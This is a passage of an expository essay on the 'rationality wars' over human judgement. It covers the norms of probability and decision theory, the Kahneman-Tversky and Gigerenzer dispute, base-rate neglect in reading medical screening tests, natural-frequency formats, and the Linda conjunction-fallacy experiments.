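# Are People Irrational? The Heuristics-and-Biases Debate and Rational Accounts of Human Judgement

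## What the dispute is about

Research on human rationality compares how people judge and choose with standards for how they ought to. These standards, called norms, may be rules of logic, probability theory or decision theory. A bias is a systematic departure from a norm, as opposed to random error, and calling a departure a bias does not imply that it is a fault. Since the 1970s psychologists have reported dozens of biases. Critics have replied that many of them result from the design of the test, the choice of norm, or a sensible use of limited time and information. Economists, philosophers and governments have joined the dispute, which is now known as "the rationality wars".

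The dispute began with an abrupt change of opinion. In 1967 two psychologists, Peterson and Beach, surveyed 110 articles and judged that statistical theory gave "a good first approximation" to the way people draw inferences. They described people as intuitive statisticians. Six years later Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance", and in 1974 their article in *Science* described a dozen biases and the mental shortcuts they believed caused them. The pessimistic view attracted more attention. Gigerenzer (2024), the best-known critic of Kahneman and Tversky, reports in his personal history, *The rationality wars*, that by 2020 other authors had cited the 1974 article more than 15,000 times and the 1967 review 479 times.

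Experiments on human judgement changed between 1967 and 1974. In a study that Tversky ran as a doctoral student under Ward Edwards, each of 24 participants sat alone before a box containing a random device and had 1,000 trials, or about an hour, to learn the odds. Once Tversky joined Kahneman, the typical experiment became a short written problem that took a few minutes and gave no chance to learn. Psychologists now distinguish between learning a probability from a written statement (description) and learning it by seeing outcomes as they occur (experience). Lejarraga and Hertwig have since examined the change of method across 604 experiments. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, think this difference in method can bridge much of the divide, since errors are larger in one-off described problems and shrink when people can practise with feedback.

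Experience does not correct every error, though. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, point to work by L. J. and J. P. Chapman, who showed lay people and clinical psychologists a series of cases. Both groups saw links between diagnoses and symptoms that seemed to fit, such as paranoia and peculiar eyes in a patient's drawing of a person, and they continued to see those links when the data contradicted them.

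### Three norms

Most of the argument concerns three rules. The simplest is the conjunction rule, which holds for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. Similarly, Kahneman and Tversky point out that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, because the week is part of the year.

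Bayes' rule governs how far evidence E should move someone's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether H is true or false. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence arrives. The natural prior is often a base rate, the frequency of the thing in the population. Suppose someone draws a name at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the description of that person would fit 40% of engineers and 10% of lawyers. The chance that the person is an engineer is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.07), or about 63%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the same description gives about 90%. A judge who gives the same answer in both situations has broken the rule.

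For choices, the norm is expected utility. It multiplies the value u of each possible outcome by its probability p, and sums:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility equals money, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the conditions on preferences that underlie expected utility. A person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not run in a circle. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R must be as good as Q. Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility,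 whether or not they calculate it.

All three norms can test for coherence, which is consistency among a person's own judgements. Correspondence is the agreement of those judgements with the facts. A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in a desert is coherent but nearly always wrong. Someone who puts the probability of A at 30% and of "A and B" at 31%, when the true figures are 29% and 28%, is incoherent but very close to the facts. As Bhui and colleagues note, beliefs that matched the world exactly would also have to be coherent, but beliefs that are only approximately accurate need not be. Much of the dispute is over whether experiments ought to measure coherence or correspondence.

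### Four positions

Kahneman and Tversky's line of research is known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the information. On their account, people often judge how common suicide is by how easily cases come to mind, and how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles its typical member. Kahneman and Tversky named these shortcuts availability and representativeness. They grant that such heuristics are often useful, but they study the errors because errors reveal how people make judgements. Vision researchers similarly learn that people use haze to judge distance from the way mountains look closer on clear days. Kahneman and Tversky also concede that errors, which they at first studied only as a method, had become "a significant part of the message".

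Gerd Gigerenzer and the research group he built in the 1990s defend ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic is rational when it succeeds in the environment where people use it. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its surroundings to the blades of a pair of scissors. One of the group's heuristics, take-the-best, decides between two options using only the most valid cue. It does well where one cue matters far more than the others. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, suits environments where the cues matter about equally.

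Gigerenzer also cites a limit that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, placed on the theory. Savage confined it to "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible state of affairs and every consequence of each act, and thought it ridiculous to apply it elsewhere. Roulette is a small world, but launching a new product is not, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Even when a problem is fully specified, the best answer may be beyond calculation. A round trip through 61 towns, for example, has more possible routes than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Gigerenzer therefore does not count departures from expected utility outside small worlds as evidence of a defect.

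The view has the awkward consequence that a rule that works in one setting may fail in another. The philosopher Stephen Stich had noticed this before the group existed. His *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes a toad that learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, yet goes on swallowing pellets of shot, rolled past it one by one, until it can hardly move. Showing that people's rules of judgement are adapted to one setting does not by itself settle how often those rules fail in modern life.

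John Anderson, an American cognitive psychologist, proposed a different procedure in 1990 under the name rational analysis. It explains behaviour as the best solution to a stated problem in a stated environment, and Anderson laid down the order of work:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the limits of its computing power.
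4. Derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare that prediction with the evidence.
6. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions and go round again.

Step 6 separates Anderson from Kahneman and Tversky. Where they would see a bias, Anderson has the researcher check whether the goal or the environment was described wrongly. This has produced some surprising predictions, but it has also opened the method to the criticism that a rational model can fit anything.

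Resource rationality, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have done most to develop, moves the mind's limits from the margin of the analysis to its centre. Its motive goes back to another worry of Savage's. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π ought, by the letter of the theory, to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Resource rationality counts that cost. Among all the mental procedures h that a person could run, the rational one is

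h* = the h that maximises { E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)] }

where the first term is the expected utility of what the procedure yields and the second is the expected price in time, memory and effort. Suppose a careful calculation would earn 10 on average and cost 4, while a rough guess would earn 8 and cost 1. The guess wins by 7 to 6, and the errors that come with it belong to the best available policy. The theory has a hole at the bottom, as Bhui and colleagues observe. Working out which procedure is worth running is itself a piece of thinking with a cost, and so on without end, which means that real people can at most approximate the optimum.

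### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

Before most of these alternatives had taken shape, the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued against the pessimists on philosophical grounds. His 1981 paper, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, opens with psychologists who drew "bleak implications for human rationality" from their results. *Reason and Rationality*, a later survey of the controversy, explains the bleak view as the claim that ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on error-prone shortcuts. Before making his main argument, Cohen remarked that it was odd that the students who failed the tests went on to staff the institutions of modern civilisation.

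Cohen argues that a philosopher who justifies a rule of reasoning must in the end rely on intuitions about whether particular inferences are sound. The philosopher looks for the simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions, tolerating a few exceptions as a physicist does with the ideal gas laws. A psychologist who describes people's competence, the ability that underlies their judgements about reasoning, idealises the same intuitions in the same way and so must arrive at the same principles. On this view, people's competence matches the norm. They still make mistakes through inattention or limited memory, but these no more show that their competence is defective than a slip of the tongue shows that a speaker's grammar is defective.

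Cohen argued that some of the experiments reveal genuine illusions, while others only test education or intelligence. In the rest, he thought, the experimenters found a fallacy where there was none, because they misapplied the right norm or chose the wrong one.

Stich challenges the assumption that everyone shares one reasoning competence. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and nobody asks which is correct. If people also differ in how they reason, Cohen's method yields several norms and no way to choose among them. Treating each person's norm as right for that person would excuse any bad reasoning that came naturally. Adopting the majority's norm would endorse a common error, because most people disregard regression, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Stich thinks people in fact defer to the reasoning of experts in the relevant field.

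Stich's objection defeats Cohen's claim that no experiment could ever count as evidence that people are irrational. It does not refute the more useful half of Cohen's case, that an experimenter who reports a fallacy must defend both the data and the norm used to judge people's answers.

### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer had argued both points since the 1980s, most provocatively in his 1991 chapter *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. Kahneman and Tversky responded in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and Gigerenzer replied in the same issue. The exchange was bad-tempered, and each side accused the other of misrepresenting its views.

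The dispute over norms was about whether the rules of probability apply to judgements of single events. Frequentist statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency and do not assign one to a unique event. Gigerenzer argued that psychologists should not score people's judgements of unique events by a rule that many statisticians would not apply to such events. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and asked whether it meant that giving a probability of 0.99 to both an event and its opposite was not a mistake. They added that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved such probabilities. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, counted five out of thirteen. He also replied that a sensible person, asked whether a patient on the verge of death was more likely to die within a week or within a year, would take the question to mean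 this week or the rest of the year, and would answer "this week".

The example shows Gigerenzer's point more clearly than the appeal to the frequentists does. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a later analysis of the exchange, concludes that he objected to his opponents taking the existence and nature of norms for single cases for granted, and that he never denied such norms exist. On this reading, his complaint is reasonable, and it has to be argued problem by problem.

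The factual dispute is clearest in the case of overconfidence. In the standard experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer. When they say 90%, they may be right only about 75% of the time. Gigerenzer reported that the effect vanished when he asked people how many of a set of questions they had got right. Kahneman and Tversky cited a study by R. S. May of students' knowledge of psychology, in which the students answered 72% of the questions correctly. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, nine points too high, but they estimated that they had got 63% right, nine points too low.

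Gigerenzer's second explanation was that experimenters choose unusually tricky questions. Among studies that drew questions at random, some found no overconfidence, while others with slightly harder questions found plenty. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a weaker claim, that judging frequencies sometimes reduces some illusions. Gigerenzer answered that he had never called every judgement of frequency valid, though the title of his 1991 chapter had encouraged that misunderstanding, and that his models predicted when the errors would appear, vanish or reverse. He did not accept the weaker claim. He maintained that overconfidence disappears completely under the right conditions, and that no other remedy for bias works as well as frequencies do. Both sides now agreed that frequencies sometimes help and sometimes fail, and their remaining factual disagreement was over how much they help.

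The two sides continued to disagree sharply about what counts as an explanation. Gigerenzer objected that representativeness and the other heuristics were labels that could fit any result. If people neglected base rates, representativeness could explain it, and if they gave base rates too much weight, anchoring, the pull of a starting value, could explain that too. Kahneman and Tversky replied that resemblance can be measured. They had asked one group to rank occupations or fields of study by how well a described person fitted the stereotype, and another group to rank them by probability, and the two rankings were nearly identical. This is evidence that something like resemblance drives the judgement. But it does not show how to predict when people will use another heuristic instead, and on that point Gigerenzer had the better argument, because a theory can fail by being indeterminate as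 well as by being wrong.

### Where opinion stands

Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, who named the rationality wars in 2002, thought the dispute was mostly rhetorical, with one side stressing the failures of human reasoning and the other its successes. In a 2024 retrospective, Gigerenzer rejects this view because he thinks the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning.

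More recent writers tend to accept that several standards have a place. *Rationality wars* (2025), a paper on the limits of reductionism, argues for a pluralism that respects the aims and methods of different fields, and faults both camps for assuming that one discipline can define rationality for every context. Kahneman had moved some way in this direction, and late in life described the standard of coherence as too demanding because no human mind could meet it. Pluralism makes the dispute less heated, but it does not tell psychologists which standard to apply to a particular result.

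Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist at Birkbeck College in London, has written the most recent surveys. Hahn's *Human Rationality* (2026), in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, stresses that even research that only describes what people do needs some view of what they ought to do. Hahn's *Human Rationality in Research* (2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, adds that the norms are incomplete, since existing frameworks don't cover many questions that feel as though reason should govern them. The entry also reports that psychologists of reasoning used to judge people by classical logic, but many now think the participants were reasoning about probabilities all along.

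A verdict on human reason in general is therefore less useful than a verdict on each reported bias, and that takes four questions.

Part of the dispute is whether the reported effects are real, and some are not. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated a well-known 1973 study in which people judged how often letters occur in different positions in words, and they found no systematic availability bias.

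Whether the norm is right depends on what the participants took the question to mean and on whether the assumptions behind the formula hold in the story they read.

One question is whether the behaviour serves people well in its usual setting. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying to swap one for another and lose money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found more than 100 studies that reported such circular preferences, but no evidence that anyone had lost money in this way. That lack of evidence means less if few of the studies looked for losses, and Kahneman and Tversky had found that most participants chose the inferior bet in a dice game with real payoffs. Behaviour can also be useful even when it rests on a mistaken judgement. Rats that fall ill after a meal with a distinctive taste avoid that taste from then on. Stich points out that natural selection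 could favour this habit even if the food were usually harmless, because avoiding poison once is worth avoiding safe food many times.

Explaining an error as a reasonable shortcut requires an estimate of how much more time and effort a better answer would have taken. That estimate has to come from evidence other than the errors themselves, because a researcher who sets it after seeing them can excuse nearly all of them.

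## Reading a medical test: do people ignore base rates?

Doctors and patients need Bayes' rule to interpret a positive screening test. The usual teaching example, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives in full, concerns mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, a base rate that doctors call the prevalence. The test detects 80% of the cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of the women without cancer, which is its false-positive rate. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

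Bayes' rule divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

P(cancer given positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive results, only 8 of them from women with cancer. Most positives are false alarms because there are 99 times as many women without cancer as with it.

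The example goes back to David Eddy, who gave a nearly identical version to what he called an informal group of about 100 physicians. As *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* recounts, the right answer was 7.7%, but about 95 of the physicians put the chance near 75%. Psychologists call this kind of mistake base-rate neglect, meaning that people give the base rate too little weight once they have other information about the case.

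### Engineers, lawyers and Harvard doctors

The best-known demonstration is about engineers and lawyers rather than medicine. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 people were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

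Because both groups read the same descriptions, the test doesn't require knowing how strongly each one points to engineering. For any description, the odds that its subject is an engineer should be (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, times as high in the group with more engineers. If the group with fewer engineers puts the probability at 50%, the other should put it at about 84%. In fact, the two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

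People did use the base rate when they had no other information. When asked how likely it was that someone they knew nothing about was an engineer, the groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But the researchers also wrote a deliberately useless sketch of a man named Dick, describing him only as 30, married, childless, able and well liked. Both groups put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 50%.

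Neglect of base rates is harder to excuse in a companion study. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 graduate students in psychology a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities and education, although other participants had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though they were told it came from a type of personality test whose predictions they expected to be right only 23% of the time.

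There is a reasonable objection to the engineers and lawyers study. Bayes' rule gives the factor of 5.44 only if someone picked the descriptions at random, and nobody did. The instructions also mentioned a panel of experts who had been "highly accurate" at the same task, which suggests that the descriptions contain enough information to tell engineers from lawyers. A participant who believed this had some reason to ignore the proportions of engineers and lawyers. The objection is weaker for Dick, whose description would not help an expert.

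In a study published in 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students, residents and senior physicians at Harvard about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, according to the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice*. They asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. The correct answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce about one true positive and 50 false positives. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that 18% of the respondents got it right and 45% answered 95%.

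More than three decades later, Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked the question again at a single hospital and found hardly any improvement. Of 61 respondents, 14 were right and 27 said 95%, according to figures from their paper quoted by Greenspun (2015) in *medicines uncomfortable relationship with math*. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that the hospital's interns and residents did no better than the other respondents.

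People can reach the answer of 95% in two ways, so the answer alone doesn't show that they ignored the base rate. Someone who ignores the prevalence and treats the disease as equally likely to be present or absent gets 1 / 1.05, or about 95%. Someone else may subtract 5 from 100, confusing the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of positive results that are correct. The question also omits how often the test detects the disease, so the official answer of 2% depends on assuming that it always does.

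### Counting people

The misreading is easy to make because the percentages in these problems refer to different groups. In the mammogram example, 80% is a share of the women with cancer, and 9.6% is a share of the women without it. Each must be multiplied by the size of its group before the two can be compared. The counts of 8 and 95 are both parts of the same thousand women, so they already reflect the base rate, and the answer is 8 out of 8 + 95. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage called such counts natural frequencies.

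Writing numbers as frequencies is not enough if the frequencies refer to separate groups. Given "80 out of every 100 women with cancer" and "96 out of every 1,000 women without it", the reader still has to do the same multiplication as with percentages. Johnson and Tubau found both sides of the debate agreed that such frequencies help little more than percentages do.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested a range of problems in both formats. About 16% of answers were right with probabilities, and nearly 50% with natural frequencies. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two evolutionary psychologists, rewrote the Harvard question in counts and got 72% correct answers, compared with 18% for the original. That comparison slightly overstates the effect of the format, because their version also supplied the missing detection rate, explained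 that a lottery had selected the people tested, and asked for an answer in the form "__ out of __".

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that evolution equipped the mind with a specialised module for reasoning about countable things, which single-event probabilities don't engage. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also appealed to evolution, but their main explanation was that counts make the arithmetic simpler. Their critics, including Girotto and Gonzalez, thought that counts help by making it obvious that the people with cancer who test positive are a subset of everyone who tests positive. If so, percentages or "chances" should work nearly as well when the wording makes the subsets equally clear. Johnson and Tubau think these views are partly compatible, since natural frequencies both clarify the subsets and simplify the arithmetic. They also note that in some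 formats people typically repeat the base rate and ignore the test, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect.

Later work has found lower success rates than the early studies did. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile twenty years of studies. Their full meta-analysis appeared in 2017, and Weber et al. (2018), in *Frequency Phobia and Probability Blindness*, cite its average success rates as 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. This is a sixfold improvement, but even then about three quarters of people answer incorrectly.

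Weber et al. found that many people who failed on problems with natural frequencies had converted the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with the formula. School may be partly to blame, since it teaches people to answer questions about chance with percentages. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Tree diagrams with the counts written in can also help, according to *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*.

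The 24% figure weakens the optimistic view of 1995 that people have sound procedures for such inferences and need only the right input. But it does not support the pessimistic view that people routinely ignore base rates, because if they did, rewriting the same facts as counts should not have improved their answers so much. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out which number is a share of which group. Researchers who count only exact answers cannot distinguish answers that are nearly right from those that are far off.

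### Poker chips and word problems

Before Kahneman and Tversky, psychologists had found almost the opposite error. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan asked people to imagine two bags of 100 poker chips. One held 70 red and 30 blue chips, and the other held the reverse. A coin toss chose one of the bags. Participants then saw 12 chips drawn from it, one at a time, and after each chip they revised their estimate of the chance that it was the mostly red bag. They then learned which bag it was and started again with new proportions. Some gave hundreds of estimates. The estimates moved in the right direction and in an orderly way, but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky turned the task into a short written question with one answer, and concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all".

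Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, asked whether this change of method was typical of the two lines of research. They compared the experiments that Peterson and Beach reviewed in 1967 with the 30 experiments in Kahneman and Tversky's four founding articles of 1971 to 1973. Two coders independently classified every experiment, then settled their disagreements face to face.

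| | Experiments in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants got feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Participants could practise | 40% | 7% |
| Real objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Problems about people | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |
| Participants received incentives | 37% | 33% |

The written style then became the norm. Lejarraga and Hertwig coded 70 later papers on Bayesian reasoning and found a median of 7 answers per person, with little practice or feedback. They found much the same in 43 experiments on judging combined events, 96 on anchoring and 92 on the wording of choices. Altogether they examined 604 experiments. In *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, a shorter account of the work, Morais and Hertwig suggest that the change happened partly because the new experiments were cheap and easy to run. Kahneman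 could arrive early and analyse the answers students had given the day before.

Lejarraga and Hertwig checked some other explanations for the conflicting verdicts. Incentives were about equally common on both sides (see table), and most participants whose background was known were students. The subject matter seemed to overlap, though the coders had trouble agreeing on how to classify it.

The correlation between method and verdict does not show that the method produced the verdict. Other things changed along with the method, and a written problem about a lawyer differs from a bag of chips in more than the chance to learn. Kahneman and Tversky also designed their problems to expose particular heuristics, so a high rate of error was to be expected. The coders recorded how experimenters ran each study, not how well the participants did. Even the two original studies are hard to compare, because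 Edwards plotted the estimates of five individuals, while Kahneman and Tversky published a single median for each group of about 56 people. Psychologists' reading habits may also have played a part. Morais and Hertwig cite an analysis of articles from 1972 to 1981, in which those reporting poor performance were almost six times as likely to be cited.

The two traditions were also measuring different things. Economists often describe how someone updates a belief with an equation that David Grether developed:

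log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In Bayes' rule, a, the weight on the log prior odds, and b, the weight on the log likelihood ratio, both equal 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism about evidence means that b is below 1. In Edwards's task, the coin toss made the prior odds 1, whose logarithm is 0, so a has no effect on the first estimate and the first chip measures b alone. The engineers-and-lawyers experiment varied the prior while holding the evidence fixed, so it measures a. A person can underweight both priors and evidence. After the first chip, each estimate becomes the prior for the next, so someone who underweights priors will keep discounting earlier chips and end up looking conservative.

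Random error in people's answers could also reconcile the findings. Ido Erev and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that such error tends to pull estimates towards the middle of the scale. If the right answer is 2%, a haphazard answer can be much further above it than below it, so the person will seem to neglect a low base rate. If the right answer is 97%, the same kind of error looks like conservatism.

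Experiments that compare the two methods directly give better evidence that learning matters. In a 2017 study described by Lejarraga and Hertwig, Armstrong and Spaniol tested 80 younger and 80 older adults on medical screening. Some read the statistics, while others watched a slideshow of representative patients and their test results. Those who read the statistics made errors about five times larger. In a similar comparison by Schulze and Hertwig in 2021, adults gave the correct probability in 18% of their answers after a description and in 79% after experience.

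Feedback on individual cases also teaches people a base rate. Manis and colleagues showed participants photographs and asked whether each person was for or against using seatbelts. Participants who got feedback learned that 80% were in favour and matched that proportion in their predictions. Those without feedback guessed "in favour" about half the time.

A slideshow of representative cases, however, makes learning easier than ordinary experience does. People who have watched it can answer by recalling how many of the positive patients were ill, which is the same simple calculation that natural frequencies allow. Outside the laboratory, people learn from small and unrepresentative samples, and a doctor may never have seen a case of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. People who learn about gambles by trying them tend to behave as if rare events mattered less than they do, whereas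 people who read the odds give rare events too much weight.

Years of practice do not seem to guarantee that doctors know the base rates. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* covers 414 family physicians with an average of 17 years' experience. Before any test, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer in the patient described was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%. For cervical cancer, the median was 5%, against 0.01%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports similar overestimates among residents, senior physicians and nurse practitioners. Using Bayes' rule correctly would not correct for these overestimates. With the mammogram from the start of the section, a physician who begins at 10% would arrive at 48%, while one who begins at 0.2% would arrive at less than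 2%. An earlier study found that physicians who had learned the low rate of pneumonia from their own patients did use it in their diagnoses, so the difficulty may lie more in getting the base rate right than in using it.

### Weak and strong evidence

Newer work on the weight people give to evidence, the b in Grether's equation, has revised the old finding of conservatism. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that a survey of about 500 experimental treatments of the simplest kind included none with very weak evidence. In every treatment, the signal was right at least 60% of the time.

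They ran the missing experiment with 500 people online. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability, and participants saw one card from it and estimated the chance of each deck. The decks contained different proportions of diamonds and spades, which the researchers varied to give 16 strengths of evidence. When a card only slightly favoured one deck, people inferred too much from it, and they treated the very weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. When a card strongly favoured one deck, people inferred too little. The change from inferring too much to inferring too little came where the card pointed to the right deck 64% of the time.

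The explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but only roughly how far it should move them, so they hedge towards a middling strength. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) give a formula for this in the working-paper version, in which S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Under this formula, a card that should raise someone's confidence from 50% to 90% raises it to only about 83%, and one that should raise it to 55% raises it to between 56% and 57%. The errors in both directions were smaller among people who had done more rounds and among those who scored better on a short test of careful thinking.

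The pattern persists when the stakes are real. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans judged a team's chances as a game unfolded. They reacted too strongly to baskets in the first quarter, which say little about the result, and too weakly to baskets in the last quarter. The researchers also studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and options on American share prices. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, but a Bayesian's beliefs must, on average, move only as much as uncertainty falls. Prices moved more than this when the outcome was far off, but the excess disappeared or reversed near the end.

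Whether people underreact or overreact to new information depends on the task. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information and asked them different questions about it. People underreacted when inferring the underlying state of affairs and overreacted when forecasting what would happen next. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) predict overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, because people attend to only part of the problem and process that part imprecisely.

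This does not explain why people misread a mammogram. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 80 / 9.6, or about 8.3, which makes it as strong as a card that points to the right deck 89% of the time. People who infer too little from strong evidence should estimate a probability below the correct 7.8%, but Eddy's physicians estimated about 75%. Their mistake must concern the base rate or the meaning of the percentages. Augenblick and colleagues varied the prior in a follow-up and estimated that people neglect it only modestly, but the lowest prior they used was one in four, far above the one in a hundred of the screening example.

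## Linda the bank teller: can two things be likelier than one?

People may fail base-rate problems simply because the arithmetic is hard. Applying the conjunction rule, that A and B together can never be likelier than A alone, takes no arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it with a sketch of an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she works as a bank teller, and another was that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

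Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students at Stanford who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so these answers break the rule. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by representativeness, meaning that people judged probability by resemblance. Another 88 students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, and 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability correlated at 0.98. Adding feminism to the statement makes it a better match for Linda, even though fewer women fit it. When the researchers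 described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Tversky and Kahneman wondered whether readers had misunderstood the question, and tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule.

| Version of the Linda problem | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
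| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 36% |

Someone choosing between the two statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. People have less reason to do so when they rate each statement separately, and the phrase "whether or not" is meant to exclude that reading. A bet pays only if the statement is true, however good a story it makes. The "whether or not" wording and the bet helped, but more than half of the undergraduates still broke the rule. In a further test, 58 students read an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist to the argument that some bank tellers are not feminists.

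Experts made this error too. Physicians ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. Across several such problems, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as likelier than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. Professional forecasters made a similar error in 1982, when separate groups each judged one statement. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%.

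Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error, which their critics later used in arguments against them. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error. Asking first how many were over 55 reduced this to 11%.

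Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had shown that 12-year-olds know a subset cannot be larger than the whole set, so Gigerenzer asks why adults should fail a test that children pass. Adults generally accept this rule too when it is stated in the abstract, and they usually obey it when counting men in a survey, but they break it when a vivid description suggests the opposite.

### What people take "probable" to mean

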